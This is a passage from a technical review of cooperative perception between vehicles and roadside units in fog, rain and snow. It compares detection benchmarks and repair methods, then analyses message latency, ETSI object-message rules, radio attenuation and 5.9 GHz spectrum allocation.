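Good scores at long delays are hard to interpret, because much of the score probably comes from stationary vehicles and from vehicles the receiving car detects by itself. Comparing these scores with the receiving car's score without shared data would show whether data 600 milliseconds old still help.

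In another test, Yazgan and colleagues added errors of up to 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees to the vehicles' positions and headings. At 70 metres, the maximum distance between cooperating cars, the largest heading error alone shifts an object by 0.7 metres. All systems got worse, but lidar and radar with the speed modules kept the highest score throughout. Radar and camera also scored well above SlimComm and the diffusion system. The best choice of sensors therefore depends on whether delays or position errors are the bigger problem.

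### Radar without weather damage

The main objection to these results is that the benchmark degrades lidar and camera data but leaves radar data unchanged, so part of radar's advantage comes from assuming that fog doesn't affect it. The detector that used radar and camera with the speed modules scored about the same in fog (65.1) as in clear weather (64.8). This is consistent with the unchanged radar data, and it also suggests that the detector barely used the camera.

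Yazgan and colleagues reply that studies have found only negligible effects of fog and rain on radar, and that no validated model of radar degradation exists. They argue that an invented model could bias the benchmark. Their defence is good for fog but weaker for heavy rain, which can leave water on the radar's cover. The 9-point gain from adding plain radar to lidar in heavy rain is therefore less certain than the larger gains in fog.

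Real radar also has problems in clear air. Its signals bounce off walls and other vehicles, creating false objects, and each sensor has its own noise. Yazgan and colleagues acknowledge not modeling these effects. Their simulated radar and camera came within 3 points of lidar and camera in clear weather and light traffic. On K-Radar, however, a detector using only real radar scored about half as high as one that combined radar with lidar.

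To test their method on real data, they used MAN TruckScenes, a set of recordings from trucks with six lidars and six radars. They selected scenes totaling about 4,000 frames, set some aside for validation and testing, and again trained only on clear or overcast weather. The test covers only the detection of cars by a single vehicle without shared data. The table gives AP@0.5.

| System | Clear or overcast | Fog |
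|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 17.70 | 25.82 |
| Lidar and plain radar | 17.40 | 24.52 |
| With the Doppler mask | 20.15 | 30.98 |
| With the mask and speed features | 20.15 | 31.92 |
| With the mask, speed features and earlier frames | 21.20 | 33.80 |

Adding plain radar to lidar raised the score by 27 points in simulated fog but lowered it by 1.3 points in real fog. In real conditions, radar helped only with the speed modules, adding 8 points in fog and 3.5 in clear or overcast weather. The complete system took 3 milliseconds longer than lidar alone.

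Even lidar alone scored higher in fog than in clear weather, because all the foggy recordings came from motorways, where fewer vehicles block each other. The fog may also have been too thin to degrade the lidar data much, which would leave plain radar with little to add. The modules contain extra network layers, and Yazgan and colleagues did not test similar layers with lidar alone, so some of the 8 points may come from a better network rather than from radar.

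A system without lidar shows a similar gap between simulated and real data. *RC-GeoCP* (2026) combines radar and cameras from several viewpoints and uses radar to choose where to look in the images. It reached an AP@0.7 of about 65 on the simulated V2X-R dataset but only 26 on V2X-Radar, which was recorded on real roads. The scenes and sensors also differ, so simulated radar is probably only one reason for the gap.

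## Tests on real recordings of rain and snow

Simulated radar has worked much better than real radar, and tests in simulated fog and snow could overstate performance in similar ways. To check this, researchers need recordings of real bad weather from at least two viewpoints at once, but few exist.

### The available recordings

*CATS-V2V* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents the first real-world dataset of two cars sharing data in bad weather. Human drivers took two sedans to ten locations, from motorways to residential streets, and made ten runs at each, producing 100 clips of 30 seconds each. The runs cover ten weather and lighting conditions, including fog, low sun, and rain and snow by day and night. Each car carried a 128-beam lidar, seven cameras and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres, but no radar.

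All the sensors' clocks agree to within 1 millisecond, compared with 20 milliseconds or more in earlier real datasets. At a relative speed of 72 km/h, a 20-millisecond error shifts an object's apparent position by 40 centimetres.

Researchers could use CATS-V2V to test a car with and without a peer's data in the same real fog. However, Li and colleagues left detection tests to a later study, and no detection results seem to have been published as of December 2026. In the group's next paper on bad weather, *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026), Li, Cao and colleagues instead tested single-camera detectors on images from KITTI, an older dataset, with weather added by computer. They point out that the vehicles on the road can change between repeated drives. The fairest test therefore compares one car with and without its peer's data during a single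 run.

The other datasets use roadside units as peers. For *V2X-Radar*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paired one car with one roadside unit, both equipped with lidar, cameras and 4D radar. Over nine months they recorded 15 hours of driving in sun, rain, fog and snow, and chose 40 shared sequences of 10 to 25 seconds. Li and colleagues call bad-weather examples in the dataset extremely rare.

For *CoInfra*, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025) mounted lidars and cameras on light poles, about 7.5 metres above the ground, at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The main dataset comes from eight poles around a roundabout in sun, rain, heavy snow and freezing rain. In the freezing rain, ice blurred the camera images and blocked some of the laser beams, effects that the simulated datasets leave out. A smaller part of the dataset adds an autonomous shuttle bus with its own sensors, but only in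 clear weather.

### Results from V2X-Radar

On V2X-Radar, the car's lidar alone had an AP@0.7 of 7. Merging its detections with those of the roadside unit raised the score to 39, and HEAL, the best of the feature-sharing methods, reached 68. These scores combine all kinds of weather, so they don't show whether sharing helped more in rain or snow.

The gain of 61 points also looks too large. A lidar detector called CenterPoint scored 79 for vehicles of moderate difficulty on the dataset's single-car recordings. Part of the difference is because the cooperative test counts every marked vehicle, including those that only the roadside unit could see. But the car alone scored only 10 even within 30 metres, so its detector was probably weak. The score of 79 may be too high, since Yang and colleagues split the single-car recordings into training and test frames at random, so many test frames must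 closely resemble training frames.

Sharing helped less when the roadside data were old. With data 100 milliseconds old, HEAL's score fell from 68 to 58, and the score of V2X-ViT, another feature-sharing method, fell from 52 to 39. Both still did far better than the car alone.

Yang and colleagues report bad-weather results only for a single car. For vehicles of moderate difficulty, lidar alone had an AP@0.5 of 43, radar alone 45, and the two together 50. Radar did slightly worse than lidar for pedestrians and cyclists. Adding radar to lidar gained 7 points, much less than the 27 points that Yazgan and colleagues found in simulated fog, and some of the 7 points may come from the combined system's different network.

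### Shared data in real rain, snow and freezing rain

Ma and colleagues made the clearest comparison so far of a receiver with and without shared data in real bad weather. They used two pairs of poles from CoInfra and treated each pole in turn as the receiver and the other in its pair as the peer. The table gives AP@0.7 for cars in rain, snow and freezing rain combined.

| Method | Car AP@0.7 |
|---|---|
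| Receiver alone | 8.10 |
| AttFuse (feature sharing) | 10.55 |
| Object sharing | 14.73 |
| V2X-ViT (feature sharing) | 25.70 |

Object sharing nearly doubled the receiver's score, and V2X-ViT more than tripled it. AttFuse also shares features, as V2X-ViT does, but gained only 2 points, so the fusion method mattered at least as much as the type of data shared.

V2X-ViT scored only about a point higher in clear weather, at 26.85. Ma and colleagues also report how many cars were found and missed, which can be used to check whether sharing helped more in bad weather. Each car counts once for every moment and every pole from which it was visible. The number the receiver found alone is the number found with sharing, minus the cars found only with shared data, plus those found only without it.

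| Weather | Cars to find | Found by the receiver alone | Found with V2X-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 264 | 43 (16%) | 96 (36%) |
| Rain | 110 | 28 (25%) | 59 (54%) |
| Snow | 226 | 29 (13%) | 69 (31%) |
| Freezing rain | 326 | 55 (17%) | 102 (31%) |

Sharing roughly doubled the number of cars found in every kind of weather, including clear weather. The increase was largest in snow (2.4 times as many) and smallest in freezing rain (1.9 times), possibly because ice also covered the peer's sensors. But the recordings come from different days with different traffic, and the same cars appear many times, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The results support the claim that sharing helps in bad weather, but give little support to the claim that it helps more than in clear weather.

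The test without sharing appears to have used the same V2X-ViT network, with only the receiver's lidar scan as input. Because that network was trained for cooperation, one trained for a single sensor might have found more cars, which would make the gain from sharing smaller.

After fusing its data with the peer's, the receiver also missed some cars it had found alone. It missed 22 of 112 in bad weather and 6 of 43 in clear weather.

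### A car that did better alone

In another test by Ma and colleagues, sharing data made detection worse overall. They used two recordings from DAIR-V2X and V2X-Seq, related Chinese datasets in which a car and a roadside unit observe the same intersection. One recording, which lasts 17 seconds and contains 29 vehicles, shows drops on the lens and a wet road. The other was made in dry weather on the same day, at a different intersection. The detector was F-Cooper, which merges two grids of features by keeping the larger value in each cell.

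| Recording | Data used | AP@0.7 | Correct detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Car alone | 45.04 | 607 | 638 |
| Rain | Car and roadside unit | 32.86 | 572 | 922 |
| Dry | Car alone | 31.45 | 1,274 | 1,374 |
| Dry | Car and roadside unit | 23.45 | 1,166 | 2,028 |

In rain, the roadside data lowered the car's score by 12 points, mainly because false detections rose by almost half. Rain is probably not the main cause of the drop, since the score also fell by 8 points in the dry recording.

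Poor alignment could be part of the explanation, since the clocks in these datasets differ by more than 30 milliseconds, according to Li and colleagues. However, small timing errors can't account for the 13-point drop in AP@0.5 in rain, because that looser threshold tolerates a lengthwise error of 1.5 metres for a typical car. F-Cooper isn't harmful in general, since it raised the lidar score on V2X-Radar from 7 to 50. A fusion method that helps at one intersection may not help at the next, so a receiving car may need to keep its own detections as a fallback.

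### How changed surroundings hide a car

In the simulated V2X-R scans, changes in a vehicle's surroundings alone could make a cooperative detector miss it, even when the lidar returns from the vehicle itself were intact. Ma and colleagues also looked for this effect in real scans and traced how it arises.

Real snowy scenes have no clear-weather versions, so the researchers deleted points from the scans instead. They first found the directions in which a lidar mounted on a pole regularly returned less than a quarter of its usual number of points in freezing rain. They deleted the points in those directions from 320 scans made in clear and bad weather, but kept every point inside a marked object. This removed about a third of all points.

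Before the deletion, V2X-ViT correctly detected 326 cars. Afterwards it missed 72 of them and found 18 it had missed before. When the same number of points was deleted at random, it lost only 10 to 18 cars. The pattern of the gaps therefore matters as well as the number of missing points.

In 47 of the 72 cases, the receiver alone missed the car both before and after the deletion, so these detections had depended on shared data. But a receiver without shared data lost cars at a similar rate, 19% (30 of 155), compared with 22% for the cooperative system.

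This is probably because each layer of a detection network computes a cell's features partly from neighbouring cells. By the time the network merges the two viewpoints, the features at a car's position also depend on the nearby road, kerbs and walls, so a gap in those surroundings can change the car's features.

To test this, Ma and colleagues ran the network on the reduced scans and, just before fusion, put back the original features around all marked objects. V2X-ViT then found 71 of the 72 missing cars and still detected the 254 that had survived the deletion. Putting back the original features in three other areas of the same size recovered none. Those areas contained fewer lidar points, but the difference between 71 and 0 is too large for that to explain.

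Some deleted points shared a grid cell with points on a car, so removing them could have changed that cell directly. When the researchers protected all such cells, 68 of the 72 cars were still missing. Restoring the features at the first stage of the network recovered only 7 of the 72, which suggests that later layers spread the effect of the deletions from the surroundings to the car.

In fog, damage to the returns from the vehicles themselves caused more misses than damage to the surrounding data in 11 of 16 V2X-R scenes. In snow, damage to the surrounding data caused more misses in 13 of 16 scenes. Restoring the features around the vehicles recovered 97% of the detections lost to changes in the surrounding data in fog and 99% in snow.

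Changing the surroundings can also improve detection. On the two DAIR/V2X-Seq recordings, the same kind of deletion removed 43 correct detections but added 70, and AP@0.7 rose from 25.7 to 28.3. On one of three V2X-Radar recordings, random deletion did more harm than the freezing-rain pattern. The experiments show that a gap in the surroundings can hide a car from the detector, but they don't measure how often real rain or snow has this effect.

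### Repairing the detections

A detector proposes thousands of boxes for each scan and discards most of them because they have low confidence or overlap with a better box. V2X-ViT missed 432 cars in the CoInfra test's recordings of bad weather. It had proposed an accurate box for 117 of them but discarded it, nearly always because of low confidence. It had proposed no accurate box for the other 315.

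Ma and colleagues developed a repair method for both cases, which leaves the detector itself unchanged:

1. A small network makes an adjusted copy of each box. It can move the box by up to half a metre along each horizontal axis and slightly change its size and heading.
2. A second model estimates how closely each original or adjusted box fits a car. It uses the shape of the box and the lidar points that the receiver and the peer measured in and around it.
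3. This estimate raises or lowers the box's confidence, and the original and adjusted boxes then compete for a place in the final list.

The table compares this method with other ways to improve V2X-ViT on the same recordings of bad weather.

| Version of V2X-ViT | Car AP@0.7 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25.70 |
| With DROR noise filter | 22.09 |
| With DSOR noise filter | 9.76 |
| With new confidence scores only | 29.27 |
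| With full repair | 29.92 |
| Trained on thinned scans | 29.11 |
| Trained on thinned scans, with full repair | 31.47 |

The full method raised the score by 4.22 points and reduced false detections from 447 to about 290. Most of the gain came from the new confidence scores. The peer's lidar data contributed about one point of that gain, so a peer can help check a box as well as propose one.

The training data included other moments from these recordings. A fairer test used heavy snow from a day not in the training data, and the score rose by 3.71 points, from 23.42 to 27.13. That recording lasts 58 seconds and contains only 15 different cars, so the result is weak evidence about snowstorms in general. The gain also varied between snowy days, and on one it was only 0.4 points.

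The repair method recovered only 6 to 8 of the 72 cars lost in the deletion experiment, depending on the training run. It recovered none of the 41 that were left without an accurate original box, and it lost 3 to 7 cars that had survived the deletion. On the rainy DAIR/V2X-Seq recording, it raised the cooperative score by 5 points to 37.86, still well below the 45.04 of the car alone.

The method is also slow, raising the typical processing time from 0.29 to 0.58 seconds for V2X-ViT and from 0.52 to 1.03 seconds for AttFuse, on a powerful graphics card and without counting transmission. At 100 km/h, a car travels 8 metres in the extra 0.29 seconds that V2X-ViT needs. Even before the repair, V2X-ViT was too slow for a lidar that scans ten times a second. The method also needs the peer's lidar points, typically 0.41 mebibytes per scan, or about 34 megabits per second at ten scans a second.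 This is more than twice what DenoiseCP-Net sent in clear weather.

Training V2X-ViT on scans with 40% of their points removed at random achieved almost the same gain without this delay. It also made the network less sensitive to missing surroundings. In a smaller deletion test on 64 clear scans, the network trained this way lost 13% of its correct detections, compared with 21% for the original.

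The filter that Ma and colleagues trained on simulated fog and snow raised AP@0.7 by 6 to 20 points in simulated weather. But DROR and DSOR, two standard filters that delete isolated points as probable snowflakes, made detection worse in real weather. They probably also deleted sparse returns from distant cars. A filter trained on real data might do better, but CoInfra has no labels that separate snowflakes from real surfaces.

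Gains of a few points can also depend on how researchers calculate AP. They usually rank the boxes from all scenes together by confidence, but the published code for V2X-DGW goes through the scenes in order. In simulated rain, the same V2X-DGW detections scored 75.4 when ranked together and 69.3 when processed scene by scene. The repair method raised the first score by 0.2 points and lowered the second by 4.0. Small differences between studies therefore mean little unless both calculated AP in the same way.

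### Late messages and CoInfra's own results

In CoInfra, each pole detects objects itself and sends its detections over a commercial 5G network to a server, which merges them. V2V has no such server, but in both cases irregular delays force the receiver to either wait for the slowest message or miss objects.

Most messages took 20 to 50 milliseconds. Weather had little effect on the average, which was 32 milliseconds in busy hours in both clear weather and snow. But the share of messages that took over 100 milliseconds rose from 0.16% in clear weather to 0.42% in snow.

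Ning and colleagues made the waiting time depend on recent delays. For each pole, the server tracks the average delay μ and the standard deviation σ, a measure of how much the delay varies. It then waits for

ΔT = the largest value of μ + 2σ among all poles

For example, an average of 32 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 12 give a waiting time of 56 milliseconds. If a message arrives later, the server corrects the objects' positions for the delay, assuming constant speed, and gives them less weight. If a pole's message hasn't arrived by the deadline, a motion model can predict its objects' positions from earlier messages.

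In a test with recorded delays, this rule made 99% of the merged reports ready within 57 milliseconds, down from 76. The average time fell only from 44 to 42 milliseconds. All messages arrived before the deadline in 97.9% of cases, and the predictions filled the remaining gaps without losing any objects. The average position error stayed at 0.19 metres.

The real message age would be considerably longer, because the test left out the time each pole needs to process its sensor data, about 52 milliseconds on average. Including it brings the total closer to 95 milliseconds, even before the server sends the result to a car. Ning and colleagues used annotated positions with small random errors in place of real detections, so the test shows how the system handles delay but leaves out objects that the sensors miss in snow.

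They tested detection separately, with all eight poles. When the network received the merged lidar data, its AP@0.5 for cars and trucks was 98.6 in sun and 97.4 in heavy snow. For pedestrians and cyclists, the score fell from 65.7 to 57.1. When each pole sent finished detections instead, the score for cars and trucks was 81.5 in sun and 80.5 in snow. They reported no score for a single pole, so the results don't show how much either kind of sharing helped.

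These scores are far higher than the 25.7 that Ma and colleagues measured at the same roundabout. The looser IoU threshold and the use of eight poles instead of two explain part of the difference. Ning and colleagues also assigned individual moments to training and testing at random. Since the sensors recorded ten times a second, many test scenes must be nearly identical to training scenes.

The tests with the shuttle bus came closer to measuring what a car would gain. Ning and colleagues counted a vehicle as visible if at least 30 lidar points fell on it. The shuttle's own lidar made 64% of vehicles within 30 metres visible, and combining its data with data from the poles made almost all of them visible. The shuttle could see every nearby vehicle at once 35% of the time on its own and 98% of the time with the poles. These drives took place in clear weather, so the gain comes from seeing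 around obstacles.

### Fixed peers and moving peers

Most of these results would probably be worse if the peers were moving cars instead of roadside units, because cars are harder to align and have a lower viewpoint. Motion also distorts a car's lidar scan. A lidar takes a tenth of a second to turn once, and a car at 72 km/h travels 2 metres in that time, so its software has to correct every point for the movement. Roadside lidars don't need this correction, although other vehicles still move during their scans.

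A sensor on a pole also scans the same place every day, so Ma and colleagues used clear-weather scans to map the fixed background around each pole. They then rejected low-confidence boxes that contained only background points, which raised V2X-ViT's score by about one point. A moving car would need a detailed map of every road to do the same.

Other differences make a pole a worse peer than a car. It can't drive closer to a hazard, and ice can build up on its sensors when nobody is there to clean them. The lidars on the CoInfra poles have 32 beams, compared with 128 on the cars in CATS-V2V. If the receiver and the peer both had better lidars, the receiver would probably detect more cars on its own and have less to gain from the peer, but the peer's data would also be better.

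Results from the two datasets with a car as the receiver are inconclusive. Roadside data helped greatly on V2X-Radar but reduced performance on DAIR/V2X-Seq, and neither result isolates the effect of weather. CATS-V2V could provide a direct test with two moving cars, but researchers would have to add realistic position errors and delays, because its positioning and clocks are more accurate than those of ordinary cars. They would also need another dataset to measure how much a second car's data helps when the receiving car has radar.

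## Latency, data rate and the radio link in bad weather

The detection tests mostly relied on the assumption that data from another car would reach the receiving car. In traffic, the radio signal has to cross the same rain, fog and snow as a lidar pulse, and all nearby cars share a narrow band of frequencies near 5.9 GHz. The shared band is a bigger problem than the weather, because even a violent rainstorm removes less than a tenth of the signal's power over 300 metres, while compressed lidar data from a single car could fill the whole band.

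Three types of radio can link cars directly. IEEE 802.11p, a form of Wi-Fi for moving vehicles, is called DSRC in the United States and ITS-G5 in Europe. LTE-V2X adapts 4G mobile technology so that cars can transmit to each other without a cell tower, and 5G sidelink does the same with 5G.

### Rain, fog and snow on the radio path

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) provides a formula for the loss in rain, which it fitted to calculations of how raindrops scatter radio waves. In ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005), the loss in decibels per kilometre is

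γ = kR^α

Here R is the rain rate in millimetres an hour, and k and α depend on the frequency and polarisation. At 6 GHz, the listed frequency closest to 5.9 GHz, k is 0.0007056 and α is 1.59 for horizontally polarised waves. Rain of 25 millimetres an hour therefore weakens the signal by 0.12 dB per kilometre, or 0.04 dB over 300 metres. At 60 GHz, k is 0.8606 and α is 0.7656, so the same rain weakens the signal by 10 dB per kilometre. Vertically polarised waves lose slightly less at both frequencies.

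| Rain (mm/h) | Loss over 300 m at 6 GHz | Loss over 300 m at 60 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 dB | 1.5 dB |
| 25 | 0.04 dB | 3.0 dB |
| 100 | 0.32 dB | 8.8 dB |

The ITU formula covers only rain. At 60 GHz, oxygen in the air also weakens the signal by about 15 dB per kilometre, or 4.5 dB over 300 metres, in any weather. At 5.9 GHz this loss is negligible.

If a 5.9 GHz link and a 60 GHz link each have a maximum range of 300 metres in dry air, rain of 100 millimetres an hour cuts the range to about 290 metres at 5.9 GHz and about 190 metres at 60 GHz. These figures assume that only distance, oxygen and rain weaken the signals.

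Fog has even less effect on the radio signal. Fog with a visibility of 50 metres contains roughly half a gram of water per cubic metre. The usual approximation for droplets much smaller than the wavelength gives a loss of about 0.004 dB at 5.9 GHz and 0.3 dB at 60 GHz over 300 metres. Light loses 78 dB over the same distance. A radio message about the stopped van therefore gets through fog that hides the van from cameras and lidar.

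Dry snow weakens radio waves very little, because ice absorbs much less of their energy than liquid water does. The loss in wet snow is harder to predict, since melting flakes act like large, irregular drops. Even if wet snow caused five times the loss of rain with the same water content, snowfall equivalent to 10 millimetres of rain an hour would weaken a 5.9 GHz signal by only 0.04 dB over 300 metres, compared with 7.5 dB for a 60 GHz signal.

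These calculations leave out water, slush and ice on the antenna, which may explain why Smith and colleagues' radar lost 20 dB in a storm when the ITU formula predicts about 12 dB. A film of water matters less at 5.9 GHz, where the wavelength is 5 centimetres, but a thick layer of wet snow on a roof antenna could still weaken the signal. The road also reflects part of the signal towards the receiver, where it can strengthen or weaken the direct wave, and water or snow on the road changes this reflection. A truck between the two cars would probably weaken the signal more than any of these effects.

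Few field measurements of direct V2V links in rain or snow are available to check this. The closest evidence comes from CoInfra's roadside units, whose average delay was the same in snow as in clear weather, although very late messages were more common in snow. The units sent their messages over a commercial 5G network, so other network traffic could explain the difference. A better test would be to drive the same two cars along the same road in dry weather, rain and wet snow, with clean and snow-covered antennas, and record the share of messages that arrive at each distance between the cars.

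### Requirements for the link

The most detailed requirements for the link come from 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that defines mobile networks. ETSI's *5G; Service requirements for enhanced V2X scenarios* (2026), the European edition, includes a category called "extended sensors" for vehicles that share raw sensor data, processed data or live video. It uses "lower" automation to mean that a human is mainly responsible for watching the road, and "higher" to mean that the system is.

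| Data shared between vehicles | Automation | Maximum latency | Reliability | Data rate | Minimum range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor information | Lower | 100 ms | 99% | 0.13 Mbit/s | 1,000 m |
| Sensor information | Higher | 50 ms | 99% | 10 Mbit/s | 1,000 m |
| Sensor information | Higher | 10 ms | 95% | 25 Mbit/s (peak) | not given |
| Sensor information | Higher | 10 ms | 99.99% | 25 Mbit/s | 500 m |
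| Sensor information | Higher | 3 ms | 99.999% | 50 Mbit/s | 200 m |
| Sensor information, imminent collision | Higher | 10 ms | 99.99% | 1,000 Mbit/s | 50 m |
| Video | Lower | 50 ms | 90% | 10 Mbit/s | 100 m |
| Video | Higher | 10 ms | 99.99% | 90 Mbit/s | 400 m |
| Video | Higher | 10 ms | 99.99% | 700 Mbit/s | 200 m |

The rate in the first row follows from 3GPP's figures of 1,600 bytes per message and ten messages a second. Reliability is the probability that data arrives within a given delay. Latency is the time from when one vehicle's application sends the data to when the other vehicle's application receives it, so it excludes the time spent on sensing and detection.

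These figures are design targets for particular uses of 5G, not measurements of what a car needs in fog. A range of 1,000 metres is generous for a warning about a stopped van, since a car at 100 km/h on very slippery snow needs about 211 metres to stop. The rates of 10 Mbit/s and more make sense only for sharing raw data, features or video, and video is least useful in fog because the sender's camera can't see far either.

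3GPP also requires the system to support a relative sideways position accuracy of 0.1 metres between vehicles, which would be enough to place the van in the correct lane.

SAE International's J3224, the standard for the American SDSM, covers the same service for vehicles and roadside units. It defines the structure and flow of the messages, the elements that describe detected objects, and the requirements for the equipment that exchanges the messages.

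### When a car reports an object

The European rules for object messages determine how often the receiving car hears about the van. In the CPM standard, ETSI (2023) recommends that a vehicle decide every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds what to send. Some roadside units may do so every 50 milliseconds. With the default settings, the sender includes another vehicle in the next message if at least one of these conditions applies:

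- The sensors have detected it for the first time since the last decision.
- It has moved more than 4 metres since the sender last reported it.
- Its speed has changed by more than 0.5 metres per second.
- Its direction of travel has changed by at least 4 degrees.
- The sender has not reported it for a second.

A car travelling at 100 km/h moves 2.8 metres in 100 milliseconds and 5.6 metres in 200, so a peer that decides every 100 milliseconds what to report will report the car five times a second. A stopped van meets the first condition once and after that only the last, so the peer reports it once a second. Pedestrians, cyclists, animals and other objects follow a different rule. If the peer hasn't reported one of them for half a second, it should report all of them, so it reports a fallen tree twice as often as a stopped van.

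Fog could delay the first report of an object. By default, the sender reports only objects with a quality score above 3 out of 15, and a van that the sender's lidar detects intermittently may not pass that threshold for several scans.

### Message age, step by step

Sending the data is only one of several steps that add to the message age. The table shows the estimated time from the lidar measurement until the receiving car uses a newly detected object. The estimates assume that both cars' lidars scan ten times a second, that the peer decides what to send every 100 milliseconds, and that the cars use LTE-V2X.

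| Step | Average (ms) | Longest (ms) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 50 | 100 | One lidar rotation takes 100 ms |
| Detection | 52 | 67 | CoInfra's average; DenoiseCP-Net with unfiltered data in snow |
| Waiting for the next object message | 50 | 100 | ETSI's shortest default interval for vehicles |
| Waiting for a radio slot | 50 | 100 | LTE-V2X chooses a slot up to 100 ms ahead |
| Transmission | 2 | 2 | 1,600 bytes at 6 Mbit/s |
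| Waiting for fusion | 50 | 100 | The receiving car merges data once per scan |
| Total | 254 | 469 | |

The total delay ranges from about a quarter to almost half a second. Tests that used delays of 300 to 500 milliseconds were therefore realistic, even though the radio transmission takes only a couple of milliseconds. Cutting the combined time for the slot and the transmission to 3 milliseconds, 3GPP's strictest limit, would reduce the average total only from 254 to 205 milliseconds. Synchronising the peer's detector with its object messages could save as much without changing the radio.

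An 802.11p radio listens to the channel and transmits as soon as it is free, without waiting for a reserved slot. This usually takes less than a millisecond when traffic is light. Volk and colleagues used delays measured between real cars in their simulation, and these delays, 5 to 22 milliseconds, were also well below the 100 milliseconds that LTE-V2X allows for the wait for a slot. 5G sidelink can use slots shorter than LTE's one millisecond, and it can repeat a message when a particular receiver reports that the message didn't arrive. These differences follow from the designs, and road tests may give other delays.

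Larger messages can take too long to send. DenoiseCP-Net's grid takes up about 180 kilobytes per scan in clear weather. At 6 Mbit/s, sending one grid takes 240 milliseconds even if no other car transmits. The next scan is ready after 100 milliseconds, so the sender falls further behind with every scan.

### Lost messages

On a busy channel, lost messages can matter more than delayed ones. With 802.11p, two cars that are out of range of each other may both detect a free channel and transmit at the same time, so their messages interfere at a car between them. LTE-V2X cars reserve a repeating slot, typically for 5 to 15 messages. If two cars pick the same slot, their messages can keep colliding for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds at ten messages a second. The two cars also can't receive each other's messages in that slot, because a radio can't transmit and receive on the same channel at once. Neither system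 confirms that a broadcast message has arrived, so the sender can't detect a loss and resend the message.

If each message arrives with probability q and the sender repeats the information every T seconds, losses add an average delay of

T(1 − q)/q

When 90% of messages arrive, lost messages add an average delay of 0.02 seconds for a moving car that a peer reports every 0.2 seconds, and 0.11 seconds for the stopped van, which is reported once a second. When only 50% arrive, the average added delay rises to 0.2 seconds for the car and 1 second for the van.

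In the earlier wet-road example, the receiving car could stop in time if the warning arrived no more than 2.8 seconds late. If the peer passes the van in the next lane at 100 km/h and can detect it up to 40 metres ahead and behind, the van is within its sensor range for 2.9 seconds, long enough for three reports. The receiving car misses the warning only if all three are lost. If losses are independent, the chance of this is 0.1% at a delivery rate of 90%, 2.7% at 70% and 12.5% at 50%. The chance is higher if losses come in runs, as they can with LTE-V2X.

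A simple remedy would be to repeat a newly detected stationary hazard in every message for the first second. Sending ten reports instead of one would add little traffic, and even at a delivery rate of 50% the chance of losing all ten would be 0.1%. ETSI recommends rules for which objects vehicles should include in messages, but provides a setting that lets senders apply different ones.

### How much data each car sends

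The most data-heavy level of sharing needs more than 10,000 times as much data as the lightest. The table gives the data rate for one car sending ten messages or scans a second.

| Data | Mbit/s per car | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Status message | 0.03 | 350 bytes |
| Object message | 0.13 | 1,600 bytes |
| Radar points | 0.2 | 128 points with five numbers each |
| Lidar grid, dense fog, filtered | 6.6 | DenoiseCP-Net |
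| Lidar grid, clear weather | 14.4 | DenoiseCP-Net |
| Neural features, compressed 32-fold | 13 | Calculated example |
| Lidar points, 32 beams | 34 | Typical scan in CoInfra |
| Lidar points, 128 beams | 295 | Calculated example |
| Neural features, uncompressed | 410 | Calculated example |

The status message size is in the middle of the 300 to 400 byte range that ETSI lists for messages between vehicles in a basic platoon, a group that drives close together. The size of an object message depends on how many objects the sender detects, and 3GPP gives 1,600 bytes for basic sensor sharing. For combined perception and manoeuvre data at the lower level of automation, it allows 6,500 bytes, or 0.5 Mbit/s.

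The 128-beam example assumes 1,800 measurements per beam in each rotation and 16 bytes per point, which comes to 3.7 megabytes per scan. The feature example assumes a grid of 200 by 100 cells with 64 four-byte numbers in each, which comes to 5.1 megabytes. Uncompressed features can therefore take up more space than the lidar scan they came from.

Fog shrinks object messages as well as lidar grids, because a peer that detects fewer vehicles has fewer to report.

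### The 5.9 GHz band in the United States

In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American radio regulator, set aside 75 MHz of spectrum for vehicle communication. In 2020 it opened the lower 45 MHz to Wi-Fi, partly because the 802.11p services it expected had not developed in 20 years. The final rules, *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), reserve the remaining 30 MHz, from 5,895 to 5,925 MHz, for LTE-V2X and related cellular technology. American 802.11p systems must stop transmitting on 14 December 2026.

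The FCC gives priority to messages that protect life, then to other public safety messages, and then to everything else. Bosch, the car parts maker, asked the FCC to reserve part of the band for messages that protect life. The FCC refused, though it had reserved such a channel in 2006, when the band was still 75 MHz wide.

Carmakers don't yet use all of the remaining spectrum. 5GAA, an association of carmakers, mobile operators and equipment suppliers, reports in its guide *5.9 GHz Second Report and Order* (2025) that the industry is using LTE-V2X in the upper 20 MHz. Adding the lower 10 MHz would require a second radio in each car. 5GAA also considers 5G sidelink "not applicable in North America", partly because there is no spectrum for it beyond the 30 MHz. It argues that LTE-V2X exceeds all requirements for today's V2X safety operations. That is plausible for status messages, but the 20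 MHz channel can't provide the 25 Mbit/s or more that 3GPP lists for most sensor sharing at higher automation.

### The 5.9 GHz band in Europe

The European Commission's *Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/1426* (2020) provides a wider band, from 5,875 to 5,935 MHz, for safety-related transport systems. Road vehicles share it with urban railways, which use the upper part for train control. The CPM standard supports both ITS-G5 and LTE-V2X, so the message format does not commit European carmakers to either radio technology.

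Europe originally divided the road band into 10 MHz channels. In November 2025 CEPT, the association of European telecommunications regulators, concluded that two neighbouring channels could form one 20 MHz channel, as IGARR's *EU new frequency channels for radio equipment* (2026) explains. But from 5,905 to 5,925 MHz, only roadside units may use the wide channel to send to vehicles until there is a way to protect the railways. The European Commission drafted an amendment on this basis. Messages between cars therefore have at most the 40 MHz below 5,915 MHz.

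Wider channels make it easier to send large messages quickly, but they don't increase the total spectrum available. Two cars using separate 10 MHz channels can send about as much data in total as two cars taking turns on one 20 MHz channel.

### Ten cars sharing lidar grids

An 802.11p radio usually sends safety messages at 6 Mbit/s in a 10 MHz channel. Faster modes, up to 27 Mbit/s, need a stronger signal and so have a shorter range.

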